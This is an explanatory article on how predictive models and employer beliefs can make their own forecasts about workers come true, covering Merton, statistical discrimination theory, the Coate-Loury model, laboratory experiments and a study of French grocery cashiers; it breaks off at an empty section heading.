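# Self-fulfilling AI predictions in hiring and workforce management

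## What it means for a prediction about a worker to make itself true

A self-fulfilling prediction helps to bring about the outcome it forecasts. Employers and public agencies use statistical models to forecast which applicants will perform well, which employees will leave and which jobseekers will benefit from help. They use these forecasts to decide whom to hire, train, promote or assist, and those decisions can change the outcome. A forecast may therefore turn out right for reasons that have little to do with how good it originally was.

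Suppose a company hires 1,000 people a year and uses a model to estimate who will quit within twelve months. The model marks 200 of them as likely to leave, solely because they live more than an hour from the office and long commutes happened to go with early departures in a small batch of old records. Commuting in fact makes no difference, and 20% of new hires would quit after the usual forty hours of training, wherever they live. But managers are reluctant to train people they expect to leave soon, so they give the 200 commuters only ten hours each. The commuters struggle, and 40% of them quit. At the end of the year, the records accurately show 80 departures among the 200 commuters and 160 among the other 800, so the people the model marked left at twice the rate of the rest. When the company refits the model with the new records included, 200 new cases support the link between commuting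 and quitting, which was originally a coincidence, and next year's commuters will get ten hours of training too.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, opens with a close parallel from lending. A bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost pushes the borrower into default. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, quoted in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023), extended the worry to employment, writing that marking someone as a bad hire makes work harder to get and so raises the chance that the person becomes unemployable.

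### How a workforce model is built and used

Developers build a workforce model from records of past employees or applicants. Each record contains features, which are facts available before the outcome, such as previous jobs, test results, pay, shift pattern or distance from work. It also contains a label, which is the outcome the organization later recorded, such as a performance rating or whether the person was still employed after a year. A fitting procedure searches for the formula that best reproduces the labels from the features. Given a new person's features, the formula returns a score, the model's prediction about that person. The employer may set a standard, meaning a score or test result a person must reach to be hired or promoted, or may let managers decide how to use the scores. Because jobs and applicants change, developers periodically retrain the model by repeating the fitting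 on data gathered while the previous version was in use.

Fybish and Susnjak point out that supervised learning, which fits formulas to labeled examples, assumes a fixed source of data that the model's own predictions cannot alter. That assumption often fails in a workplace, because predictions can affect the outcomes used as labels. Whether someone is still employed after a year, for example, depends partly on the training, shifts and supervision that the employer chose, and the employer may have considered the score when choosing them. Computer scientists study the general problem as performative prediction.

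Companies often divide the work in a way that hides this dependence. King and Mertens cite a *Harvard Business Review* article that advises firms to separate their statisticians and programmers from the managers who use the results. Its example is an industrial company that was repeatedly short-staffed. A small team forecast the availability of workers from vacation time, absenteeism and the work rules in labor contracts, and managers received a simple display of projected needs and necessary actions. Managers didn't have to deal with the mathematics, but this arrangement leaves developers with little idea of what managers do in response to a forecast. A manager who sees a forecast come true also has no reason to ask the developers why.

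### Merton's definition and its near neighbors

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes "a false definition of the situation" that evokes new behavior, which makes "the originally false conception come true". In Merton's example, a sound bank fails in 1932 because its depositors hear a rumor that it is insolvent and line up to withdraw their money. The economist Robert Shiller warned in June 2026 that panic over mass job losses from AI could also be self-fulfilling (Fortune, 2026), but that is a different subject because such a forecast works through public mood and not through a score on a person.

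Merton applied the idea mainly to race and work. White unionists defended their exclusion of Black workers by saying that Black workers broke strikes and undercut wages. But thousands of Black workers, unemployed after the First World War and shut out of the unions, had taken jobs from employers whose workers were on strike because few other employers would hire them. The exclusion had caused the behavior that the unionists used to justify it. Merton called this "a reign of error", since the prophet can always cite the course of events as proof. Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers, which gave him evidence that exclusion was the cause. The invented company could run the same kind of test if, for a year, it gave every new hire forty hours of training.

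Later writers have both loosened and tightened the definition. King and Mertens define a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that comes true because of how people used it. The prediction need not start out false, and the outcome might have happened without it. A commuter who quits because a prediction led to poor training still counts, even if low pay would have driven the same person out a month later. Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tightens the definition by requiring that at least some of the people involved fail to understand that their own belief helped produce the result. The looser definition is more useful for workforce models, because the records used to retrain a model will look the same whether or not the manager knows that untrained people leave.

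Many accurate predictions are not self-fulfilling. If a model marks an employee whose work permit expires in the spring as likely to leave, and the employee leaves in the spring, the prediction was right but did not cause the departure. King and Mertens also describe a teacher who expects a pupil to do well and would have graded even a mediocre essay generously, but the pupil's essay is excellent by any measure. The teacher's expectation made the high grade certain but did not cause it. Personnel records alone would not distinguish cases like these from self-fulfilling predictions, because the prediction is correct in all of them.

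A prediction can also defeat itself, which Merton called the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. For example, a manager who learns that a valued engineer is likely to leave offers better hours, and the engineer stays. Fybish and Susnjak compare two hospital models. A high predicted risk of readmission prompts follow-up care, which keeps the patient out of hospital. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The effect of a score for the risk of quitting depends largely on whether the employer responds to a high score with more support or less. Self-defeating predictions at least look wrong afterwards, so someone may investigate. But if developers retrain the model on the records of workers who stayed because of extra help, it will rate similar workers as low-risk, and the help may stop.

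Bias is a separate fault from self-fulfillment, because a model can be biased before anyone acts on its predictions. If past supervisors rated women's work too low, a model fitted to their ratings will give women low scores from its first day. Those scores may later come true if managers respond with dull assignments that lead to weak results, but they may equally well stay false. Research on algorithmic fairness has concentrated on bias and discrimination, and Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, criticize it for paying little attention to the ethics of predictions that influence their own outcomes.

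A prediction can also fulfill itself without any prejudice behind it. King and Mertens imagine police captains who receive daily forecasts of crime hotspots, which a software bug has made essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted places, where they record more crime, so the forecasts look sound. Another only rotates which officers cover those places, finds no match between forecast and crime, and starts to look for the fault. A third steers officers away from the predicted places to spare them stress, so few crimes are recorded there, and this captain can also see that something is wrong. Only the first captain, whose response made the forecasts look accurate, gets no warning. King and Mertens call such errors "errors without error signals". The usual quality check, comparing predictions with outcomes, is therefore most reassuring where the employer has done most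 to produce the outcome.

### Noisy tests and shaped workers

Economists came to the subject by asking why employers without prejudice might treat equally able groups differently. Two explanations from the early 1970s are both now called statistical discrimination, although they describe quite different processes.

Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, considered an employer who sees a test result equal to the applicant's true skill plus a random error. The employer's best estimate of skill is a weighted average, which Onuchic (2023) sets out in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*:

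estimated skill = γ × test result + (1 − γ) × group average

Here γ is the variance of true skill divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test error. A noisier test makes γ smaller, which moves the estimate from the individual's result toward the group average.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Let groups A and B both have an average skill of 50 with a variance of 100. Let the test error have a variance of 25 for group A and 100 for group B, so that γ is 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B. Applicants who get 70 on the test receive an estimate of 66 if they belong to A and 60 if they belong to B. At a test result of 30 the order flips, with 34 for A and 40 for B. The average estimate is 50 in both groups. If pay simply equals estimated skill, neither group earns less on average, and for this reason Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*,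 denied that Phelps had described economic discrimination at all. A hiring standard changes the picture. If the employer takes only people with an estimate of 62 or more, members of A need a test result of 65 and members of B need 74. About 9% of group A get in, against 4.5% of group B. (With a standard below the average, B would come out ahead.)

Phelps gave noisier tests only a few lines of his short note, as "a further case". Most of the note concerns employers who believe that Black applicants are less qualified on average, or that their qualifications vary more. Aigner and Cain found it implausible that tests would be more reliable for Black workers than for white ones, citing evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less well for Black students. In every version, however, workers' skill is fixed before the employer meets them, and the employer's beliefs do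 not change it. A more reliable test for group B would shrink the gap.

Kenneth Arrow's 1973 argument, as Onuchic recounts it, starts when workers are still deciding whether to acquire a skill. If employers expect few members of a group to be skilled, they will discount a good test result from that group. Its members then gain less by training, so fewer of them train, and the employers turn out to be right. Groups that began identical now differ in skill, so an audit of the employers' beliefs would find no error. Coate and Loury (1993) later formalized this argument in *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes*. Phelps had made a similar point in a parenthesis, remarking that discrimination is "self-perpetuating" if prejudice causes the disadvantage.

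Whether competition between employers will remove the problem depends on which process causes it. An employer who wrongly thinks group A is more able will overpay its members, and Aigner and Cain doubted that such mistakes could last in a competitive market unless all current and potential employers made the same one. Their argument is reasonable for simple mistakes, but it doesn't apply to Arrow's process, in which the employer's belief is correct at the moment of hiring and a rival who ignored it would lose money. Aigner and Cain also assumed that neither group is completely isolated from employers. An employer who never hires from a group does not learn that it was wrong about them.

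### Three routes

In Arrow's process, the anticipation route, workers acquire more or less skill depending on how they expect to be treated, and they may do so years before any employer scores them. In the treatment route, the score changes how managers train, supervise or support a person, which changes the outcome, as it did for the 200 commuters. A score can also change the label, or recorded outcome, without changing the work. King and Mertens give the example of a teacher who grades more generously because of a favorable prediction. A supervisor who has read an employee's score can do the same with a performance rating.

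In the missing-data route, an employer has no outcome data on the people it turns down, so its errors about them go uncorrected. Fybish and Susnjak note the same gap in lending, where later data may cover only the loans that the bank approved. The usual result is an untested belief, which may be false but persists because acting on it prevents anyone from gathering the evidence that would correct it. If the invented company had refused to hire anyone with a long commute, its belief that commuters quit early would have stayed false, and the company could not have discovered this from its records.

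Untested and self-fulfilling beliefs can lead an employer to treat people equally badly, but exposing them takes different experiments. A company that turns commuters away could discover its mistake by hiring some and training them as usual. A company that already hires commuters but gives them only ten hours of training would not discover its mistake by hiring more, because each new one would seem to confirm the belief until the company changed the training.

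## How employer beliefs come true through workers' own choices

On the anticipation route, employers' low opinion of a group harms its members before they apply for a job. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury's 1993 paper, *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes*, makes Arrow's argument precise enough to determine which beliefs can last. In Arrow's model, employers paid the distrusted group less for the same work. Coate and Loury instead kept pay equal within each job and let employers choose whom to put in the better job, reasoning that unequal pay for identical work is flagrantly illegal and fairly easy to detect.

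### The model step by step

The model has many identical employers and a larger number of workers, each of whom belongs to group B or group W. Employers fill two kinds of job. Anyone can do the ordinary job, but only workers who have acquired a certain skill, called qualified workers, can do the better one. All workers want the better job, whether or not they are qualified.

Each worker is randomly assigned a group and an amount of effort needed to acquire the skill. That effort might be hard work at high school or developing good work habits, and it varies among workers in the same way in both groups. Workers then decide whether to acquire the skill. Next, each worker is randomly matched with an employer, who sees the worker's group and a test result but not the effort required or the decision. The test could be an exam, an interview or a period of monitoring on the job. It is equally reliable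 for both groups, which rules out Phelps's noisy-test explanation. Finally, the employer assigns the worker to one of the two jobs.

Let π be the share of a group that employers believe to be qualified, and let the test result θ run from 0 to 1, with higher results more likely for qualified workers. Write φ(θ) for the likelihood of result θ from an unqualified worker divided by its likelihood from a qualified one, a ratio that falls as θ rises. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a worker with result θ is qualified:

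1 / (1 + φ(θ) × (1 − π)/π)

The employer gains x_q from putting a qualified worker in the better job and loses x_u from putting an unqualified one there. The placement is worthwhile when φ(θ) × (1 − π)/π is no greater than x_q/x_u. Since φ falls as test results improve, the employer does best by setting a minimum standard, s\*(π), equal to the lowest result that satisfies this condition. The employer sets a lower standard for a group when it believes more of its members are qualified.

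Workers look at the same standard from the other side. Facing a standard s, a worker gains from the skill

β(s) = w × [F_u(s) − F_q(s)]

where w is the reward for getting the better job, and F_u(s) and F_q(s) are the chances that an unqualified and a qualified worker fall short of s. The bracket is therefore the extra chance of the job that the skill brings. It is zero if the standard is so low that everyone gets the job and zero again if it is so high that nobody does, so β rises to a peak somewhere between. A very easy standard can discourage training as much as a very hard one, which becomes important when quotas lead employers to lower it.

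A worker acquires the skill if it costs no more than β(s). If G(c) is the share of workers whose cost is c or less, then a share G(β(s)) of the group becomes qualified. A belief is self-fulfilling when

π = G(β(s\*(π)))

Employers' belief about the share of a group's workers who train, π, determines the standard they set for that group. The standard determines how much workers gain from training, and that gain determines how many of them train. The belief is self-fulfilling when the share who train equals π. Discrimination between two identical groups, W and B, can last when more than one value of π meets this condition and employers believe one value for W and another for B.

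### A worked example

Coate and Loury illustrate the model with a test that has three results: pass, unclear and fail. Suppose 40% of qualified workers pass and 60% get an unclear result, while 20% of unqualified workers get an unclear result and 80% fail. A pass then proves that the worker has the skill and a fail proves the opposite, so the employer only has to decide on unclear results. A good placement earns the employer 1, and a bad one costs 2. The worker's reward is 0.8. The cost of acquiring the skill is spread evenly across workers from 0 to 1, so if training gains workers 0.3, 30% of a group will train.

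The employer loses twice as much from a mistake as it gains from a success, so it accepts a worker with an unclear result only if there is at least a two-thirds chance that the worker is qualified. If a share π of the group is qualified, qualified workers with unclear results make up 0.6π of the group, and unqualified workers with unclear results make up 0.2(1 − π). The first share must be at least twice the second, which requires π to be at least 40%. Employers therefore accept workers with unclear results only from groups they believe to be at least 40% qualified.

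Workers who expect the benefit of the doubt are certain to get the better job if they have the skill and have a 20% chance if they don't. Training is worth 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64 to them, so 64% train. Workers who don't expect the benefit of the doubt have a 40% chance with the skill and none without it. Training is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to them, so 32% train. Since 64% is above the threshold and 32% is below it, employers who think well of one group and poorly of the other are right about both.

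| Per 1,000 workers | Group given the benefit of the doubt | Group refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified workers | 640 | 320 |
| Unclear results from qualified workers | 384 | 192 |
| Unclear results from unqualified workers | 72 | 136 |
| Chance that an unclear result comes from a qualified worker | 84% | 58.5% |
| Workers placed in the better job | 712 | 128 |
| Employer's payoff per worker | 0.496 | 0.128 |

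The payoff in the first column is 640 good placements minus twice the 72 bad ones, all divided by 1,000. In the second column, employers place only the 128 workers who pass, all of them qualified. Workers with training costs between 0.32 and 0.64, about a third of each group, behave differently depending on their group. A worker in W with a cost of 0.5 trains and an identical worker in B does not, and both choices are sensible.

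An employer who doubted the belief about B could check it in two ways, and both would confirm it. First, the test passes 40% of qualified workers, so 128 passes in 1,000 imply 320 qualified workers. Second, if the employer placed all 328 people with unclear results as an experiment, 192 of them would turn out to be qualified, or 58.5%, as it expected. The same trial would expose a false belief that had never been tested. The employer would be wrong, however, to explain the difference by some inherent limitation of group B. Coate and Loury suggest that employers who see a stereotype borne out may refuse to believe that employers' own conduct made it accurate.

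### Which beliefs last

Several self-fulfilling beliefs can also exist outside this example. Whether they do depends on how two shares compare at each standard s. The first is the share of qualified workers that employers would have to believe in to choose s, which is φ(s)/(r + φ(s)), where r = x_q/x_u is the employer's gain relative to its loss. The second is the share of workers who would train if they faced s, which is G(β(s)). A belief is self-fulfilling when the two shares are equal. When the standard is extremely low or extremely high, hardly anyone trains and the second share is smaller. If the second share is larger at some standard in between, and both change smoothly, they must cross at least twice. Coate and Loury prove that this happens whenever the reward to workers or r is big enough.

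In the smooth version of the model, the belief that nobody in a group is qualified also sustains itself, because employers then place no one from the group and its workers have no reason to train. The worked example avoids this outcome only because passing the test proves that a worker is qualified, so even workers in a thoroughly distrusted group can gain from learning the skill.

Coate and Loury test whether each solution is stable by supposing that employers base this year's standard on last year's belief, that workers respond to it, and that employers then adopt the resulting share as their new belief. In the example, any starting belief of 40% or more leads to 64% in the next round, and any lower one leads to 32%. If employers begin by thinking that 41% of W and 39% of B are qualified, the gap will grow to 32 points in the next round and stay there. The 64% and 32% outcomes are stable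 because small misjudgments around them correct themselves. A third solution, at exactly 40%, is unstable. If employers gave the benefit of the doubt to a quarter of unclear results, 40% of the group would train and employers would be indifferent about what to do, but the slightest change of opinion would move the share to 64% or 32%. Coate and Loury think that such unstable beliefs are unlikely to underlie long-lasting discrimination.

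Employers and workers both do better under the higher belief. Employers make 0.496 per worker instead of 0.128 because more of the workers they see are qualified. Workers gain from the easier standard. After subtracting what they spend on training, members of the trusted group average 0.365 each, compared with 0.051 in the distrusted group. Nobody profits from the stereotype in this model, so its persistence is a coordination failure rather than a conflict of interest.

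The equation leaves open how a pessimistic belief starts. An old injustice that made training more expensive for one group would be enough, and a difference in group size might be too. *Discrimination*, a survey of laboratory studies by Anderson, Fryer and Holt (2005), describes a 1987 experiment by Davis in which participants watched prize values drawn from two populations with the same distribution of values. About 80% of the draws came from the larger population. When participants could choose where to draw from, they took about 60% of their draws from the population they had seen more of, or about 70% if they had a list of the best past draws. Davis suggested that people remember the best candidate, who usually comes from the larger group. The 60% result was only weakly significant, but a slight bias would be enough to push a group already close to the 40% threshold past it.

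### Do workers know the standards, and do they respond?

Employers' beliefs can come true through workers' choices only if workers know, at least roughly, how employers will treat them. This condition is hard to meet because workers rarely learn an employer's standard and make many of the relevant choices at school. They do form impressions. In a job-market paper on perceived discrimination, Wicker cites surveys in which 24% of Black and Hispanic workers and 13% of white workers in the United States reported discrimination at work. But a person can experience discrimination without having any idea what a particular skill would be worth.

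The argument can hold even if workers know little about employers' standards. In the example, group B stays below the threshold as long as its members expect the benefit of the doubt less than a quarter of the time. If they expected it half the time, 48% would train and employers' caution would no longer be profitable. Workers' ignorance can also keep a stereotype in place. If employers relaxed the standard and workers never heard of it, the share who train would stay at 32% and employers would lose money on the change.

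In *the truth hurts* (Econlib, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan disputed the claim that poor prospects discourage investment. He was replying to Tim Harford's book *The Logic of Life*, which had asked why a gifted young Black person would bother to get a degree. Caplan looked at the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a large American survey that follows people through their early careers, and found that Black workers got a substantially larger return to education than others did. This is strong evidence against any version of the story in which schooling is the discouraged investment. It is weaker evidence against Coate and Loury, because employers can see a degree, and visible proof of skill can bring a larger return in the distrusted group even while the skill itself brings a smaller one. In the worked example, a pass is worth 0.8 more than an unclear result to a member of B, but nothing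 extra to a member of W, whom employers place either way.

Workers may also train when the benefit doesn't justify the cost. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, mention a 2008 experiment by Kidd, Carlin and Pot in which a computer made the employers' decisions and the workers invested too much. In the example, an increase of eight percentage points in group B's training rate would make the stereotype unprofitable. Real stereotypes of this kind would have to be further from that threshold to survive if many workers trained out of stubbornness or ambition.

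### What employers can see

The stereotype depends on employers' uncertainty about individual workers. If the test never gave an unclear result, a trained worker would be certain to get the better job and an untrained one certain to miss it, 80% of both groups would train, and the second outcome would disappear. But employers learn about individuals by watching them work. Williams (2015), in *Discrimination and learning*, lecture notes from MIT, explains how economists measured this learning with the youth survey that Caplan used, which includes scores on an aptitude test that employers had not seen. Altonji and Pierret (2001) found that, after accounting for schooling, these scores had essentially no connection with pay when people started work. After ten years of experience, the coefficient on the score in an equation for the logarithm of wages had risen to 0.069. Employers evidently could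 not see this ability at first but came to see it later, so the assumption of uncertainty holds best at hiring and weakens over a career.

The same study casts doubt on how much employers use race as a clue. If they did, the pay gap between Black and white men with similar schooling and test scores should be widest at the start and shrink as employers got to know individual workers. Altonji and Pierret found almost no gap at the start and a growing one afterwards, a pattern that Williams describes as consistent with little or no statistical discrimination by race. The model could still fit this pattern if the better job is a promotion, one of the readings Coate and Loury offer, because a gap in promotions would open up later. But an employer has usually watched a candidate for promotion for years, and the longer it has watched, the less it should need to rely on the group.

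### Why one employer cannot break the belief

If a single employer gives members of B the benefit of the doubt, the number who train does not change, because workers choose before they know which employer they will meet. Out of 1,000 workers from B, this employer places an additional 328, gains 192 from the qualified ones and loses 272 on the others, so its payoff drops from 0.128 to 0.048 per worker. An employer that understands the mechanism would still lose by acting alone. Coate and Loury conclude that employers would have to act together, or a government would have to intervene.

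This conclusion depends on each employer being small. If employers with a share m of the better jobs gave members of B the benefit of the doubt, members of B would gain 0.32 + 0.32m from training, which reaches 0.40 when m is one quarter. At that point the generous policy breaks even and other employers have a reason to copy it. A hospital or factory that provided most of the skilled work in its town could therefore change workers' incentive to train without other employers' help.

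An employer can also create a stereotype alone, among its own staff. Coate and Loury note in a footnote that fitness for promotion depends partly on what workers do in their first years at a firm, such as learning how it works and building good relations with colleagues. An employer who thinks that minority workers have less innate ability may discourage those efforts by holding them to a higher standard, and so see its opinion confirmed. This employer is in a better position than the one above, because its workers know whose standard they will face. They add that an employer who fully understood the situation would try different promotion standards to test its beliefs.

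In the worked example, the first workers to benefit from such an experiment made their choices under the old standard, so the employer loses 0.08 for each worker in the group by promoting those with unclear results. Workers who choose after hearing of the new standard each bring in 0.368 more than they would have under the old one. An employer who stopped after the first batch would record a loss and conclude that the original belief was correct. The trial therefore has to last long enough for workers to learn of the new standard and respond to it.

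### Competition between employers and between workers

As in Arrow's argument, an employer that ignores an accurate belief earns less than its competitors. In the example, it earns 0.048 per worker from group B while the others earn 0.128. This comparison assumes workers cannot choose their employer. Coate and Loury say their model does not cover competition, since all its employers hold the same beliefs. They say it would be interesting to let beliefs differ at first and give workers some choice of employer.

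If members of B could apply directly to an employer known to give them the benefit of the doubt, and count on being considered, 64% of those applicants would find training worthwhile and the employer would earn 0.496 from each. Beliefs probably differ between employers, because employers learn from the people they happen to have hired, as in the model in Lepage's *Experience-Based Discrimination* (2024). Competition is therefore most likely to fail where workers learn a general skill early and then apply widely without knowing which employers are fair, and has a better chance in a trade with a few well-known firms.

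Competition between workers can turn a small difference in employers' beliefs into a consistent disadvantage for one group. In the original model, an employer can place every worker who meets the standard, so a group suffers only if the belief about it falls below the threshold. Employers who thought that 60% of B and 64% of W were qualified would treat the two groups alike. But when one worker from each group applies for a single job and both have good test results, even that small difference can lead the employer to favor the same group every time.

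### Beliefs that arise in the laboratory

It is hard to tell from ordinary employment records whether a group trains less because of what employers believe, so economists have recreated the model in classrooms and laboratories, where they know that the groups are identical. Fryer, Goeree and Holt's *Experience-Based Discrimination* (2005) describes a classroom game that randomly assigns students to be employers, green workers or purple workers. Each worker sees a randomly drawn cost of investing in a skill and decides whether to pay it. The employer sees the worker's color and a test result, which is more likely to be good if the worker invested, and decides whether to hire.

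A stereotype can arise in the game from a chance difference between groups, but this is far from certain. Harford's popular account, quoted in Patheos' *Racism Without Race?*, makes it seem almost automatic. Employers began by looking only at test results. More green than purple workers happened to invest in the first round, and employers then became readier to hire greens with low test results and less willing to hire purples with high ones. Vecon Lab's *Statistical Discrimination* (2025), an online version of the game, notes that outcomes with no effect of color are also common in class.

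The same three economists ran laboratory versions in which the groups started out unequal, as Anderson and colleagues report. For the first ten rounds, green workers drew costs between $0.00 and $0.50, and purple workers between $0.50 and $1.00. After that, everyone drew from $0.00 to $1.00. The experimenters did not announce either arrangement. In the first ten rounds of every session, green workers invested more and were hired more often.

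In one session the difference lasted. Purple workers began to invest more as soon as costs were equal, but employers took about ten more rounds to start hiring them more often, because they never saw the choices of workers they had turned away. Even then, greens invested more and were hired more often. Two of the six employers tended to hire greens with bad results but not purples, two hired greens but not purples when the results were mixed, and two seem to have ignored color. In another session, and in a classroom run, the gap reversed. Purple workers, used to high costs, found the new ones low and invested heavily, greens cut back, and employers came to favor purples. The model allows for a lasting gap in either direction, so these reversals do not refute it, but they show that a bad start alone doesn't decide which group employers end up distrusting.

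Dianat and colleagues got a more consistent result with a simpler game and 268 participants in 15 sessions. Employers saw a worker's color and how workers of each color had behaved in the past, but no test result. Investing cost green workers 200 tokens and purple workers 600 in the first ten rounds, then 200 for everyone in the next ten. After costs were equalized, green workers still invested 83% to 89% of the time across the three sets of sessions, and purple workers 50% to 75%. Employers hired green workers in 83% to 90% of cases and purple workers in 52% to 63%. Only the difference in investment in the third set of sessions was not statistically significant.

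Hiring paid in this game if the worker had at least a two-thirds chance of having invested. In two of the three sets of sessions, purple workers invested less often than that, at 50% and 58%, so employers who avoided them were acting on an accurate belief. In the third set, purple workers invested 75% of the time but employers hired them only 63% of the time, so the employers' belief looks more outdated than self-fulfilling. Outdated beliefs were likely because participants' screens showed averages over all earlier rounds, including the ten in which purple workers had faced the higher cost. Ten rounds at equal costs are too few to show whether a gap is permanent or slowly closing.

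de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Discrimination in the Labor Market*, tested the effect of competition between workers. They divided 144 participants into groups of twelve, each with four employers, four green and four purple workers, and ran 50 rounds with no difference in costs at any stage. A worker who invested had a 75% chance of a high test result, and one who did not had a 25% chance. In half of the groups each employer considered one worker at a time. Investment ran at around 73% for both colors, and the favored color's chance of being hired after a high result was only 3.1 points better than the other's. Even this small gap is partly an artifact, because the experimenters called whichever color did better "advantaged" after the fact.

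In the other half, a green and a purple worker competed for every job. The hiring gap after a high result was 25.8 points, and it was 40.6 points when both workers had high results. In these tied cases, the advantaged worker's lead grew to 50 points in the second 25 rounds. In four of the six groups, the color that invested slightly less at the beginning had fallen behind by about round ten and never recovered.

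Unlike the employers in the theory, many participants ignored color even when using it would have earned them more. de Haan and colleagues classified 41.7% of employers in the competitive version as color-blind because they chose the advantaged worker in fewer than three quarters of ties. These employers earned roughly 10% less in tied cases than they could have. The others used color mainly to break ties, and usually hired a disadvantaged worker with a high result over a rival with a low one. Disadvantaged workers therefore still had a good reason to invest. In the second half of the experiment 51.8% of them did, compared with the 40.0% that the experimenters calculated for a market with that many color-blind employers. In the worked example, where workers don't compete for a place, it would take only a quarter of employers being color-blind to end the stereotype. In the competitive experiment,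 an even larger share kept disadvantaged workers investing, but the remaining employers still favored advantaged workers in ties.

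## How scores change the way people are managed and work

In the classroom and laboratory games, the employer's role ended once it had hired or rejected a worker. Real employers also supervise the people they hire, so a manager's low expectation, whether it comes from a score or a prejudice, can still come true through the way the manager treats the worker. The worker's skill need not change, so the same person could do well under one manager and badly under another the next day.

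### Cashiers and their managers

Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, looked for this kind of day-to-day difference in 34 stores of a French grocery chain. They followed 204 new cashiers on six-month contracts, 28% of whom had North African or sub-Saharan African names. They used names to identify minority workers because French law forbids asking employees about their ethnicity. Experienced cashiers could ask for particular shifts, but a computer program set the new cashiers' schedules to match expected demand. The new cashiers therefore worked with different managers on different days without choosing them, and minority and majority cashiers worked with the same managers under similar conditions.

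The managers took an implicit association test, in which people sort words to the left or right of a screen as fast as they can. In one round, North African names go on the same side as words such as "incompetent", and in another, French names go on that side. Managers count as biased against North Africans if they sort faster when the North African names are on the same side as the negative words. By the usual cutoffs, 66% of the managers had a moderate to severe bias and 9% had little or none.

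A biased manager might also be a bad manager in general. To account for this, Glover and colleagues compared how minority and majority cashiers' work changed between less and more biased managers. The table gives the extra change for minority cashiers when the manager was one standard deviation more biased.

| Daily measure | Average for all cashiers | Extra change for minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
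| Absence | 1.6% of shifts | +1.0 percentage point |
| Time worked beyond schedule | about 0 | −3.3 minutes |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
| Time customers took to pay | 50.8 seconds | no clear effect |

The effect on absence is large relative to how rarely cashiers were absent, while the effect on scanning speed is only about 1.5%. Nothing the manager did that day can have caused an absence, because the cashier wasn't there. But the stores posted schedules in advance, so cashiers knew which manager they would have worked under. Most of the lost minutes were at the end of the day, when minority cashiers were less likely to stay after their shift. Since the chain paid by time worked, removing the managers' bias would have raised minority cashiers' pay by an estimated 2.5%.

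Part of the gap comes from the majority cashiers, who seem to have scanned about 0.14 more items a minute under more biased managers, though that figure is only weakly significant. If the effect is real, about half of the scanning gap came from majority cashiers working faster under biased managers and half from minority cashiers working slower. It would also help explain why cashiers as a whole performed no worse under biased managers, which means a company that judged managers by their cashiers' average speed would not have noticed a problem.

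Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers, and open hostility does not seem to have caused the gap. In a telephone survey, former minority cashiers did not report that more biased managers had disliked them or given them worse registers or break times. These managers were less likely to make them clean, the least pleasant job in the store. Managers have to go over to a cashier to ask for cleaning. Biased managers may also have been less likely to ask minority cashiers to stay late. Contact with a manager appears to affect effort, since cashiers scanned 1.5 more items a minute under managers they later remembered. Minority cashiers were 1.5 percentage points less likely to remember a manager who was one standard deviation more biased.

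This evidence is indirect because nobody recorded how often managers spoke to cashiers. Only half of the former cashiers answered the survey, and the difference in recall is significant only at the 10% level. The evidence on cleaning duties is much stronger.

The managers' behavior may also have affected hiring. Over all days, minority cashiers served about 2% more customers than their colleagues, a difference that could easily be chance. On the roughly one day in nine when they worked mainly with unbiased managers, they served 9% more, which put the average minority cashier at the 79th percentile. Glover and colleagues infer that the chain held minority applicants to a higher standard because the same qualifications led to less output from minority workers in its stores. Minority cashiers were three times as likely as their colleagues to have studied beyond high school (16% against 5%).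 A model fitted to the chain's records would probably learn to mark minority applicants down in the same way. Putting minority cashiers on shifts with different managers would show that the expectation of lower output was self-fulfilling.

### Doubts about the cashier study

The schedules show that minority cashiers did worse with some managers than with others. The claim that those managers differed in bias rests on the association test, which is imprecise. When people take such a test twice, their results correlate at only about 0.56. If the difference between sittings is pure noise, it has made the measured effects too small, and the true figures are about 1.8 times those in the table. Noise of this kind would not normally produce an effect where there was none.

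The timing of the test is a more serious problem. Managers took it on average 17 months after the shifts, so some may have come to associate North African names with poor work because minority cashiers had worked badly for them for some other reason. Glover and colleagues think this is unlikely because most managers had been in their stores for more than ten years and had supervised hundreds of people, so a handful of newcomers would hardly have changed their associations. The test also used men's names, although over 90% of the new cashiers were women. But the economists concede that they cannot rule out that managers' experience with minority workers in general affected their scores. Even if it did, a manager's low opinion could be self-fulfilling if earlier cashiers had worked badly because the manager ignored them.

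It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond cashiers. Scanning speed and attendance can change within a day depending on who is in charge, whereas an engineer's results depend on training and assignments that build up over years. Glover and colleagues suggest that managers' distance could do more harm in jobs where it means less mentoring, which is plausible but untested.

The main limitation of the cashier study as evidence about workforce models is that managers in these stores did not have scores for their workers. A score is about one person, and a manager can compare it with that person's work and choose to ignore it, whereas an association in the manager's mind covers a whole group and the manager may never be aware of it. The study is good evidence that people's results depend on how much attention a manager gives them, but it does not show whether a score would change that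 attention.

### Giving managers an expectation

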